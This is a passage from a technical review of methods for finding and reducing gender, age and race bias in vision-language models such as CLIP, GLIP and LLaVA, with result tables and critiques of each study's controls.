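*Debiasing CLIP* shows how much the control can matter. It took the occupations with the largest gender gaps and compared each head's contribution to wrongly and correctly classified pictures. Heads that mattered more in the wrong answers counted as sources of bias, and heads that mattered more in the right ones as carriers of the occupation. The full method ablates the first set and strengthens occupation-related content in the second. These are the gaps in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where each unmodified model had the largest gaps:

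| OpenCLIP model | Unmodified | Ablation only, chosen heads | Full method, random heads | Full method, chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 43.9 | 30.5 | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 35.3 | 18.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 33.4 | 27.4 |

Treating random heads achieved 53% to 85% of the full method's reduction. One likely reason is that the ten occupations were the worst ones before the change, so anything that reshuffles the model's errors will tend to shrink their gaps. Across all the test occupations, treating random heads in ViT-L/14 raised the average gap from 12.9 to 14.6 points, while treating the chosen heads lowered it to 9.8. Treating random heads also cut the same model's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 15.2% in a test on photographs of birds. The choice of heads does matter, but without the random control, the whole reduction would have been attributed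 to it. The paper has no random control for ablation alone, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 54.7 to 43.7 depends on the choice of heads.

### Four heads in CLIP's image encoder

Yasser and colleagues looked for the heads behind the doctor and nurse errors. They used a CLIP ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, whose image encoder has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. The test set was 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations, and the model labelled 64.30% of them correctly. The search for heads had five steps:

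1. For each head and occupation, average the head's contribution over all photographs of that occupation.
2. Make a concept direction for each occupation and each gender by averaging the text embeddings of five phrases. Those for "female" include "Woman" and "She".
3. Calculate the cosine between the head's average contribution and each direction.
4. Keep the head if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation. It must match one gender direction more strongly than the others by a set margin, and it must also have a minimum match with the occupation.
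5. Try 2,400 pairs of thresholds, ablating the heads that each pair selects. Choose the pair that gives the lowest bias without reducing accuracy.

This left four heads, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which shows how strongly the predicted label depends on gender. It compares the number of people who received each label (O) with the number expected if gender made no difference (E):

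E = people in the group × people who received the label / N

χ² = sum over groups and labels of (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N × (m − 1)))

N is the number of people, and m is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. With two genders, m − 1 is 1. V is 0 if men and women receive the labels in the same proportions, and 1 if the label always gives away the person's gender. For the doctors in FACET, with all labels other than "doctor" and "nurse" combined, the counts are:

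| Predicted label | Men, observed | Men, expected | Women, observed | Women, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 67 | 45.6 | 24 | 45.4 |
| Nurse | 71 | 105.8 | 140 | 105.2 |
| Other | 42 | 28.6 | 15 | 28.4 |

These give χ² = 55.7 and V = √(55.7 / 359) = 0.39. With all 42 labels kept separate, V is 0.399.

For the control, Yasser and colleagues drew four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times:

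| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Overall V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four chosen heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

Ablating the chosen heads lowered V by only 0.019, or 5%, and raised accuracy by 0.42 points. The drop in V is far outside the range seen when ablating random heads. The accuracy gain is about two standard deviations above the random average, so it is less certain.

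The 5% may understate the effect on stereotyped errors. The threshold search used the average V of the occupations with a significant gender gap, but the overall figure of 0.381 can't be that average, because only nurses (0.450) and doctors (0.399) have a V above 0.3. It probably comes from one table of all the photographs. In that case, it also reflects the different jobs of the men and women in FACET, so even a perfect classifier would score well above 0.

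The effect on doctors was much larger:

| Heads ablated | V for doctors | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Head 4 of layer 23 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

A single head in the last layer accounts for 87% of the reduction in V and about 90% of the reduction for craftspeople. Before ablation, the model labelled 38.6% of the women in that group as sellers, but only 14.2% of the men. Ablating all four heads lowered the figure for women to 31.0%.

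### Did the test choose its own answer?

Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds by their effect on bias in the same photographs they used to report the result, which they acknowledge risks circularity. They give three answers. First, the search selected thresholds, not individual heads, and they ranked the heads using the text directions. Second, random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect. Third, other evidence supports the result, since many of the female doctors moved to the correct label, and TextSpan, which names heads with text, described the main head with phrases such as "A photo of a woman".

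The random control is weaker evidence than it seems because the chosen set was the best result of a search over 2,400 pairs of thresholds, while each random set was a single draw. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the results for random sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 would lower V by only about 0.007. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring V on the other half would show how much of the effect is due to luck in the search.

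### Errors that move, and age bias that stayed

Ablation moved some errors instead of removing them. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 19 occupations with a significant gender gap and fell in seven. It fell most for nurses, by 5.4 points, because the model now labelled more of them as doctors. Among craftspeople, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men and rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women, which reversed the gap. Yasser and colleagues warn that removing a head that favours one group can make the model favour another, and they present ablation as a diagnostic test, not a correction.

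One reason for these side effects is that the same head may encode both a person's gender and the association between gender and occupation. In photographs of birds, *Debiasing CLIP* found some heads that seemed to link the background with the type of bird and others that represented the background itself. For gender and occupation, its method found the same heads in both roles. Ablating them therefore probably removes information about gender that the model may need for other tasks.

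The same search found three heads for age, but ablating them only lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age gap was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Ablation slightly raised the recognition rate for young guards and left the rate for older guards unchanged. The test included only 29 older guards, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

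Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias is spread more widely through the network, but they leave open the possibility that the ranking method works badly for age. Some of the phrases support the second explanation. For instance, "adult" stood for middle age, although it also describes most young and older people in the photographs. There was also less age bias to find, with significant gaps in seven occupations, compared with 19 for gender. The main gender head was also on the age list, and ablating the three age heads reduced gender bias (by 0.015) more than age bias.

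The search also covered only the last four layers, so it would miss a head that detects gender or age earlier.

### Is the bias in the image or the text?

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, compared whole modules instead of single heads. They studied GLIP, an object detector that receives a picture and a list of object names and marks where each object appears. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module in which the two exchange information. The measure of bias is based on false positives, which are reports of objects that are not in the picture:

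bias = sum over objects of |false positive rate for pictures of men − false positive rate for pictures of women|

For 66 kinds of object in COCO, the score was 1.434, or an average of about two percentage points per kind. The detector more often falsely detected indoor objects in pictures of women and vehicles in pictures of men. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, chance alone produces a positive score. Comparing two random halves of the men's pictures gave 0.278, and the same comparison for the women's pictures gave 0.359.

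The researchers then removed gender information from one input at a time, on COCO and on a smaller dataset called PASCAL-Sentence:

| Change to the input | Bias, COCO | Bias, PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Person masked out of the picture | 0.967 (−32.6%) | 0.664 (−13.0%) |
| "Man" or "woman" replaced with "person" in the text | 1.212 (−15.5%) | 0.720 (−5.6%) |

They also left the input unchanged and replaced only the activations of the image encoder's attention heads with those from the masked picture. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the picture itself.

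Weng and colleagues conclude that image features contribute more than twice as much to the bias as text features, but the changes they compare are not of equal size. Masking a person also removes their clothes, posture and anything in front of them, while the text change replaces a single word. The study has no control that masks an equally large part of the background. On COCO, two thirds of the bias remained when the person was hidden. Much of this remaining bias may come from the scenes, since photographs of men and women often show different places.

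The researchers based their correction on this diagnosis. One small network finds each face, another classifies its gender, and a program pastes a stock face of the other gender over it. The detector then uses the average of the features from the original and altered pictures. Averaging reduced bias by 22.0% on COCO and 9.0% on PASCAL-Sentence. A similar correction for the text, which averages the features of "man" and "woman", reduced it by 7.8% and 1.2% respectively. The image correction lowered the standard detection score on COCO only slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2. These results fit the claim that the image side matters more for this detector. However, the researchers did not try averaging with a second face of the same gender, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from disturbing the picture.

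### A layer-by-layer test of visual assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, came to a different conclusion about visual assistants. (This is not the team that studied skin tone in captions.) They asked eight assistants questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", once with the person's labelled gender and once with the other gender. In the language of causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes:

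- The treatment is the change of gender word in the question.
- The mediator is the set of activations in one layer.
- The outcome, Y, is the model's tendency to answer "yes".

The researchers ran the question with the wrong gender again, this time mixing in activations from the original question at one layer. The new activations were 40% original and 60% reversed. They then compared two quantities:

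total effect = Y(reversed question) − Y(original question)

effect through the layer = Y(reversed question) − Y(reversed question with the layer altered)

Dividing the second by the first gives the layer's share. The shares of different layers do not add up to 100%, because the same information passes through many layers in turn. A share can also exceed 100% if the other routes push the answer the opposite way. These are the results for four of the assistants on FACET:

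| Assistant | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Image encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | 0% |

In all four, the effect was largest in the deeper language layers. But when the researchers asked InstructBLIP-7B about skin and hair instead of gender and occupation, the image layers had slightly larger effects than the language layers. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against treating the pattern of effects across layers as a fixed property of a model.

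These shares may reveal little about stereotypes. If the photograph shows a man, "no" is the right answer to a question about a female nurse, so the total effect partly measures whether the assistant detects the wrong gender. The comparison between layers is also hard to interpret. If the researchers had replaced a language layer's entire output, the later layers would have received exactly what they received in the original run, and the answer would have been the same for every layer. The differences between layers therefore show how the rest of the network responds to a partly replaced output, not how much of the gender information each layer holds.

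### Did the measured effect predict where to intervene?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their measurements could guide a correction, which few studies of this kind do. They chose six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, weakened some of the weights in one layer at a time, and measured the change in a bias score on 1,000 FACET photographs. The last column shows the result of reducing these weights by 30%:

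| Layer | Size of measured effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | 0.0384 | +0.043 |
| Language 16 | 0.0685 | +0.003 |
| Language 31 | 0.0755 | +0.182 |
| Image 0 | 0.0390 | +0.183 |
| Image 15 | 0.0404 | +0.160 |
| Image 23 | 0.0400 | +0.161 |

Zhao and colleagues count a rise in the score as an improvement. Intervening on language layer 16, which had the second-largest measured effect, gave almost no change in the score, while intervening on image layer 0, which had one of the smallest, gave the greatest change. They report a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's measured effect and the change in score, and conclude that the measured effect does not identify the best place to intervene.

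Six points from one model are too few to show even that the correlation is weak, because a correlation of 0.33 across six points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.90. The six published pairs also give a different correlation, about −0.18, which means larger measured effects tended to go with slightly smaller changes.

The bias score also has problems. By the paper's definition, it is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a rise should mean more errors, not fewer. The result for image layer 23 is also suspicious, because the score rose by the same 0.161 however much the researchers weakened the layer. They suggest the change may not have reached that layer, but then the score should not have moved. They also warn that apparent gains in the image layers may only mean the assistant processes images less accurately. The experiment is a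 good example of how to check a diagnosis, but its result is weak evidence either way.

### Why the studies disagree

Weng and colleagues traced bias mainly to images, while Zhao and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity in language layers. The simplest explanation is that Weng and colleagues removed gender from the picture or the text, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed only a word in the question, which favours finding sensitivity in the language layers.

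LLaVA's image encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs, and swapping them should have no effect. InstructBLIP's results in the table fit this expectation, but LLaVA's shares of 34% and more do not, and they may come from a flaw in the procedure.

The models differ too, as Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, found by applying one method to two of them. They fine-tuned either the image side or the text side on photographs that contradict gender stereotypes and kept the other side fixed. They then measured how well each model identified the gender of people at work. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

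| Model | Part trained | Accuracy, one person | Gap, one person | Accuracy, two people | Gap, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 94% | 6 | 56% | 30 |
| CLIP | Text | 94% | 5 | 57% | 17 |
| CLIP | Image | 97% | 0 | 58% | 8 |
| PaliGemma2 | None | 63% | 33 | 68% | 45 |
| PaliGemma2 | Text | 99% | 1 | 75% | 7 |
| PaliGemma2 | Image | 40% | 3 | 56% | 18 |

Training the image side worked better for CLIP, and training the text side worked better for PaliGemma2, which attaches an image encoder to a language model. In the last row, with one person in the picture, training PaliGemma2's image side nearly closed the gap, but only by making the model worse than chance for both men and women. This again shows why an auditor should not judge by the gap alone.

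Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder and PaliGemma2's text side are the more biased parts. But they measured where training helps most, which is not necessarily where the bias arose. PaliGemma2's text side has about five times as many parameters as its image side, so training can change it more.

A correction that suits one design may also fail on another. In *ViD* (2026), Zhao and some of the same colleagues attribute stereotyped associations in visual assistants to the language side. When they applied Weng and colleagues' correction to LLaVA, the model's fairness score on FACET fell from 0.927 to 0.737. Higher scores are supposed to be better, but the paper's formula gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it is unclear what the score measures.

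### Readable, sensitive or correctable

These studies use "located" in three senses. It can mean that an auditor can detect the association in the activations of a part of the model, that changing that part changes the stereotyped behaviour, or that editing it reduces the stereotype and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact.

The three age heads in CLIP matched phrases about age, but ablating them hardly affected age bias. Kavuri and colleagues' results concern whether the association can be corrected and do not show which activations carry it.

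The best evidence that sensitivity and correctability can differ comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the model GPT-J gets right, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into a single layer.

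Edits did not work best in the layers where restoring activations helped most, as they should have if facts were easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer tested, which left little variation to explain, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. The result concerns facts about cities and may not carry over to stereotypes or image encoders, but it is a good reason not to assume that the most sensitive layer is the best one to edit.

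For gender in CLIP, the main head that Yasser and colleagues found is readable, and the model's labels for doctors are clearly sensitive to it. It is not yet clear that the association is correctable there. Showing that it is would require an edit that helps female doctors without the 5.4-point loss for nurses, tested on photographs not used to choose the head, and a comparison with edits elsewhere, including simple changes to the final embedding.

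## How well do corrections work without concept extraction?

A correction built on readable concepts is worth the extra work only if it outperforms simpler corrections. Most simpler corrections for CLIP-style models change the text embedding so that "a photo of a nurse" is no closer to pictures of female nurses than to pictures of male ones. Those for captioning models and visual assistants retrain the model, edit its output or change how it chooses words.

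### Four corrections for CLIP-style models

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | Puts two learned vectors in front of every query | The model's weights, photographs labelled by group, captioned pictures |
| Projection | Removes the same directions from every text embedding | A list of phrases that name the groups |
| BendVLM | Removes different directions for each query | Photographs labelled by group, a language model |
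| SANER | Passes every text embedding through a small trained network | Captioned pictures, a list of gendered words |

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) left CLIP unchanged and trained a prefix for its text prompts. They trained a small classifier to predict a person's gender from the similarity of their face to ten phrases, such as "a photo of a smart person", and trained the prefix to make the classifier fail. This lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.233 to 0.073. But the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five fell from 85.9% to 64.2%, because one way to hide gender is to give every picture nearly the same score. When the researchers also trained the prefix to match pictures with captions, MaxSkew was 0.113 and the share rose to 88.5%. The rise above the original 85.9% probably comes from training on captions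 from the same collection as the test captions, since training the prefix only to match pictures with captions gave 90.6%.

Projection needs no training. If d is a direction of length 1 that stands for maleness, then

corrected z = z − (z · d) d

The toy embedding of "a photo of a doctor" was (0.96, 0.28), where the first number stands for medicine and the second for maleness. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (0.96, 0), which has no maleness component. But if more of the men than the women in the auditor's photographs wore medical clothing, the estimated direction could be (0.37, 0.93), and removing it would leave (0.73, −0.29). That embedding has lost some of its medical content and leans female about as much as the original leaned male.

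Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, remove several directions at once. The columns of a matrix A are the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged:

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

corrected z = P₀z

This also removes whatever the phrases have in common. Because a few phrases give only a rough estimate of the right directions, the researchers calibrate the matrix with pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They look for the P that minimises

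|P − P₀|² + (λ / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of |Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ|²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, and the second pulls the two embeddings in each pair together. A formula gives the solution directly.

The calibrated projection halved gender MaxSkew on FairFace for a small CLIP model, from 0.206 to 0.102, but hardly changed it for a larger one (0.206 to 0.200). Chuang and colleagues also tested the larger model on classifying hair colour in CelebA, where gender is a misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 72.8% without a correction, 71.1% with the plain projection and 76.1% with the calibrated one.

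Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, argue that one fixed direction cannot suit every query, because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not match that between a baby boy and a baby girl. Their method has two steps:

1. A language model rewrites the query as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". The program projects out the differences between these and the original query, along with general phrases for men and women.
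2. The program finds the 100 photographs of men and the 100 of women that best match the query in a labelled reference set. It then changes the embedding as little as possible to make its average similarity to both sets equal.

With two groups, the formula for the second step works out to be another projection. If δ is the average embedding of the chosen photographs of men minus that of the chosen photographs of women, and z′ is the result of the first step, then

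corrected z = z′ − (z′ · δ / |δ|²) δ

The program then rescales the result to length 1. The direction now comes from pictures instead of phrases, so it can capture differences that the phrases miss.

In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to correct only texts that don't specify gender. They take a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and create three versions, about a person, a woman and a man. They train a small network to make the "person" version equally similar to the other two. A second training goal keeps the embedding of the original caption close to what it was, so that words such as "woman" keep their meaning. They train on 170,624 captioned pictures from COCO and need no group labels, because they get the groups from the words in the captions.

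They compared three of the methods on the same CLIP model. The scores are gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace pictures:

| Correction | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Learned prefix | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |

SANER did best in every column. The learned prefix, trained on phrases containing adjectives, nearly halved the bias for adjectives but did little for occupations and nothing for activities.

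Gerych and colleagues used stereotype words from So-B-IT, such as "terrorist", and retrieved 500 FairFace pictures for each. These are the MaxSkew scores for a smaller and a larger CLIP model:

| Correction | Gender, smaller | Gender, larger | Race, smaller | Race, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.808 | 0.772 |
| Projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.797 | 0.717 |
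| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.553 | 0.462 |

Projection roughly halved gender skew in the larger model but made it much worse in the smaller one, so the result needs testing before use. BendVLM did far better, but the comparison favours it because its reference photographs came from the same dataset as the test photographs, while the projection methods used no photographs. A company whose users' pictures look different from its reference set might see a smaller benefit.

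### Lost meaning and new biases

The most serious side effect of projection is that it also removes gender from texts that mention it on purpose. In the toy example, "male doctor" might be (0.6, 0.8) and "female doctor" (0.6, −0.8). After projection both are (0.6, 0), so searching for either returns the same pictures.

Hirota and colleagues measured this loss by putting corrected text encoders into Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the projection, only 58% of the pictures for prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" showed women, and 79% of those for the male prompts showed men. With SANER, as with the original encoder, all the pictures matched the gender in the prompt. The projection figures may overstate the problem, because Chuang and colleagues use only the calibration, without P₀, when they correct image generators. Gerych and colleagues avoid the problem by not correcting queries that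 mention gender.

A query's meaning can also depend on gender when the text does not mention it. Berg and colleagues give the example of "19th century dockworker", a search for which mostly male results are accurate. SANER and BendVLM would both treat this query as gender-neutral and push the results towards balance. Neither method distinguishes stereotypes from facts, so someone has to decide which queries to correct.

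Reducing gender bias can increase race bias. When Gerych and colleagues corrected queries about hair colour for gender, race skew rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with the projection and to 0.837 with BendVLM. (The paper labels these figures KL divergence and the smaller ones beside them MaxSkew, but the labels must be swapped, because KL divergence cannot exceed MaxSkew.) With only BendVLM's second step, race skew was 0.594, about the same as without a correction. The first step takes its directions from text and removes more of them, and either difference could explain the increase.

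Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in DebiasCLIP, Berg and colleagues' released model, but they compared it with a CLIP model that had a different image encoder. Gerych and colleagues used the same encoder for both models and got mixed results. On UTKFace, another face dataset, race MaxSkew for stereotype words fell slightly, from 0.451 to 0.434, but KL divergence rose from 0.114 to 0.158. In Berg and colleagues' own test on FairFace, which used milder words, race MaxSkew fell by 40% after training on gender alone. So the effect on race seems to depend on the words and pictures in the test.

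### Corrections for captions

Equalizer, introduced by Burns and colleagues in 2018, aims to stop captioning models from inferring a person's gender from the scene. Training penalises the model for favouring either "man" or "woman" when the person is masked out of the photograph, and rewards a confident choice when the person is visible. The method needs an outline of each person, which COCO provides but many datasets do not.

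The Equalizer reduced gender errors, but its high LIC score showed that the rest of the caption revealed more about gender. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, conclude that a correction has to address two biases at once: guessing gender from the context, and choosing words because of gender. The trade-off plausibly arises because a model trained to focus more on the person has a stronger gender signal when it chooses the other words.

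Their method, LIBRA, trains a separate model to edit captions:

1. Hide the gender words in a human caption and have a classifier guess the gender from the rest. If the guess is wrong, swap the gender words, so that the caption fits the stereotype but not the picture.
2. Hide 15% of the words in a caption and have a language model fill the gaps. Keep the new caption only if it makes the person's gender clearly easier to guess.
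3. Apply both changes to some captions.
4. Train the editing model to recover the original human caption from the photograph and the distorted caption.

The trained editor can correct captions from any model without access to that model's internals. In one example, it changed "a man wearing a suit holding a banana" to "a man in a jacket holding a banana".

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia report that LIBRA reduced both gender errors and stereotyped wording in most of the captioning models they tested, so reducing one does not have to increase the other. The evidence is weaker for stereotyped wording, because LIBRA's training examples are chosen by how easily a classifier can guess gender from a caption, which is close to what LIC measures. A lower LIC is therefore partly a result of training the editor on something close to the test. The researchers also warn that captions get higher standard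 quality scores when they copy annotators' habits, such as describing women as "posing" and men as "standing". A small drop in those scores after a correction therefore doesn't necessarily mean the captions are worse.

### Five corrections for visual assistants

Girrbach and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, audited 22 open assistants before trying to correct five of them. They used 5,000 photographs, balanced by gender, and left out any in which another assistant could recognise a job. They asked the assistants whether the person pictured had one of 20 personality traits or 21 work skills, or suited one of 40 occupations. The assistants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

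For each item, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and women. An assistant's bias score is the share of items with a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001), so a tiny but consistent gap counts as much as a large one. The photographs also showed different men and women, whose clothes or expressions may have influenced some answers.

All 22 assistants had significant gender differences for more than 65% of the traits. They tended to link "moody" and "arrogant" with men. On average, they clearly linked five skills with women, including "multitask", and two with men, "lead" and "work under pressure". Their associations for occupations followed the gender split in the US workforce, from carpenters, who are mostly men, to hairdressers, who are mostly women. Most of the LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM assistants had significant differences for under 40% of the occupations,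 while three InternVL2 models had them for over 80%. The assistants seldom chose "unsure", even though a photograph can't show traits such as arrogance.

The researchers then tried five corrections:

- Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights in the language model's transformer layers.
- LoRA leaves those weights alone and trains small additions to them.
- Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors that go in front of every prompt.
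- Pruning removes attention heads and other units that matter for the bias but little for general ability.
- Prompt engineering adds an instruction, for example not to judge people by their gender or race.

Pruning estimates a weight's importance from how much a small change in it would affect a loss L, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

importance = |(∂L/∂w) × w|

The program calculates this for general ability and for bias, subtracts the bias value from the ability value, and removes the units with the lowest resulting scores. This method uses a model's internals without determining what any part of it represents.

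The researchers trained the corrections on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested them on the other half, with new photographs and wordings. The bias columns show the average share of items with a significant difference. The last three columns show the change in score on general benchmarks, relative to the original score:

| Correction | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | Seed-Bench-2 |
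|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% | −73% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

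Prompt tuning removed most of the measured bias but badly damaged the assistants. Pruning was worse than full fine-tuning on nearly every measure. Girrbach and colleagues recommend LoRA for a cautious correction and full fine-tuning for a stronger one. On a fourth benchmark, MMMU, full fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.26 to 0.31, but the starting score is so close to the score expected from guessing that the gain means little.

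The results behind these averages differ widely between assistants. Fine-tuning halved InternVL2-8B's bias for traits and almost eliminated its bias for skills and occupations, but it increased the bias of LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five.

### Combining answers for different groups

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, published in August 2026, leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the assistant is writing. The method, CED for short, works as follows:

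1. Train simple classifiers on 1,000 labelled photographs per group to find a gender direction in each layer that processes the picture.
2. Shift the picture's representation along these directions, away from the person's apparent gender.
3. For each word of the answer, compare the predictions from the original and the shifted representation, and find the later language layer where they differ most.
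4. Combine the two predictions at that layer, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain about a word, and choose the next word from the result.

This correction partly relies on concepts, because its first step finds concept directions. But the researchers choose the concept in advance and supply the labels, and no step breaks the model's representation into readable parts.

The main test used the ten most biased pairs of occupations in GenderBias-VL. The table gives bias in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. With the explanation prompt, the assistant has to identify possible biases in the answer options before choosing. The projection removes gender directions from the picture's representation.

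| Assistant | No correction | Explanation prompt | Projection | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 (68.5%) | 13.6 (62.1%) | 22.4 (68.7%) | 7.9 (68.9%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 (77.7%) | 7.4 (69.9%) | 15.5 (76.7%) | 4.1 (76.0%) |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 (76.1%) | 14.2 (75.7%) | 16.0 (75.9%) | 9.1 (78.8%) |

CED reduced bias by an average of 61%, with little change in accuracy. On a test of racial stereotypes with real faces, it reduced bias by 48%. In open-ended descriptions of people at work, the gap between the stereotyped words used for men and for women shrank by 38%. Accuracy on MMBench fell by an average of 0.9 points, and generating 128 tokens took 7.8 seconds instead of 5.5.

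These are the strongest results described here for any correction of visual assistants, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each assistant and benchmark, using a tenth of the benchmark's data, so a user with a different task might not find the right setting. They also report no control that shifts in a random direction.

### When indecision counts as fairness

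Girrbach and colleagues trained their assistants to reduce this loss:

L = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

The loss rewards the assistant for being undecided about everyone, which also closes the gap between men and women even though the loss has no term for gender. After fine-tuning or prompt tuning, the probabilities in the researchers' examples were nearly even across all three options. Indecision is better than confidently calling a stranger arrogant, but an assistant that picks at random between "yes" and "no" still makes the claim about half the time. The right answer would be "unsure", which the loss does not reward. Spreading probability over the options may also explain part of the drop in performance on general benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions.

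Some benchmarks have the same weakness. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that counts "cannot be determined" as correct when the picture and text leave the answer open. An assistant that always gave this answer would get full marks on those questions. An assistant that refused every question about people would also show no gap between groups, although refusal rates can differ between groups, as GPT-4o's did for obese people.

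The explanation prompt can lower a model's bias score while making its answers worse. For one picture of a legal secretary, LLaVA-1.5 without correction gave the right job a probability of 94%, and 77% when the person's gender was changed. With the prompt, these probabilities fell to 16% and 6%. The gap shrank, but the model now got both pictures wrong. With CED, the probabilities were 76% and 82%. A test that includes questions the picture does answer can therefore distinguish a fairer model from one that has become vague or wrong.

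### Corrections that do not carry over

A correction can also work on the test it was designed for and fail on others. Berg and colleagues' prefix, trained on FairFace, cut MaxSkew by 69% on FairFace but by 37% on UTKFace, where a related measure that considers the whole ranking rose by 17%. When trained on UTKFace instead, the prefix cut MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8%.

Girrbach and colleagues' corrections carried over to traits, skills and occupations that were not in the training half. But the questions had the same multiple-choice format and the study covered only gender, so it does not show whether a fine-tuned assistant would write less stereotyped descriptions or treat people of different races more equally. CED has results for both open-ended text and race, but it needs a new set of labelled photographs and directions for each attribute. Its developers have tested it only on gender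 and race, partly because few benchmarks or labelled collections exist for other attributes.

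## Does editing extracted concepts correct bias better?

Projection can remove medical content from an embedding along with gender. If a sparse autoencoder has separate features for "male" and "doctor", a correction could change the first and leave the second alone.

A random control is as important for testing whether editing extracted concepts beats simpler corrections as it is for ablation. An autoencoder never reconstructs an embedding perfectly, so passing an embedding through one can change a model's results even when nobody edits a feature.

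### Switching features off in CLIP

An and colleagues introduced a method called DeBiasLens in February 2026. It has five steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, using FairFace pictures, or of its text encoder, using captions of pictures of men and women.
2. For each group, list the features that are active for at least 90% of its examples. Cross out any that reach 90% for another group too.
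3. From the features left, take the one with the highest average activation. For gender, this gives one feature for women and one for men.
4. Set these features to zero and let the decoder turn the result back into a vector, v̂.
5. Blend v̂ with the original vector v:

corrected v = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

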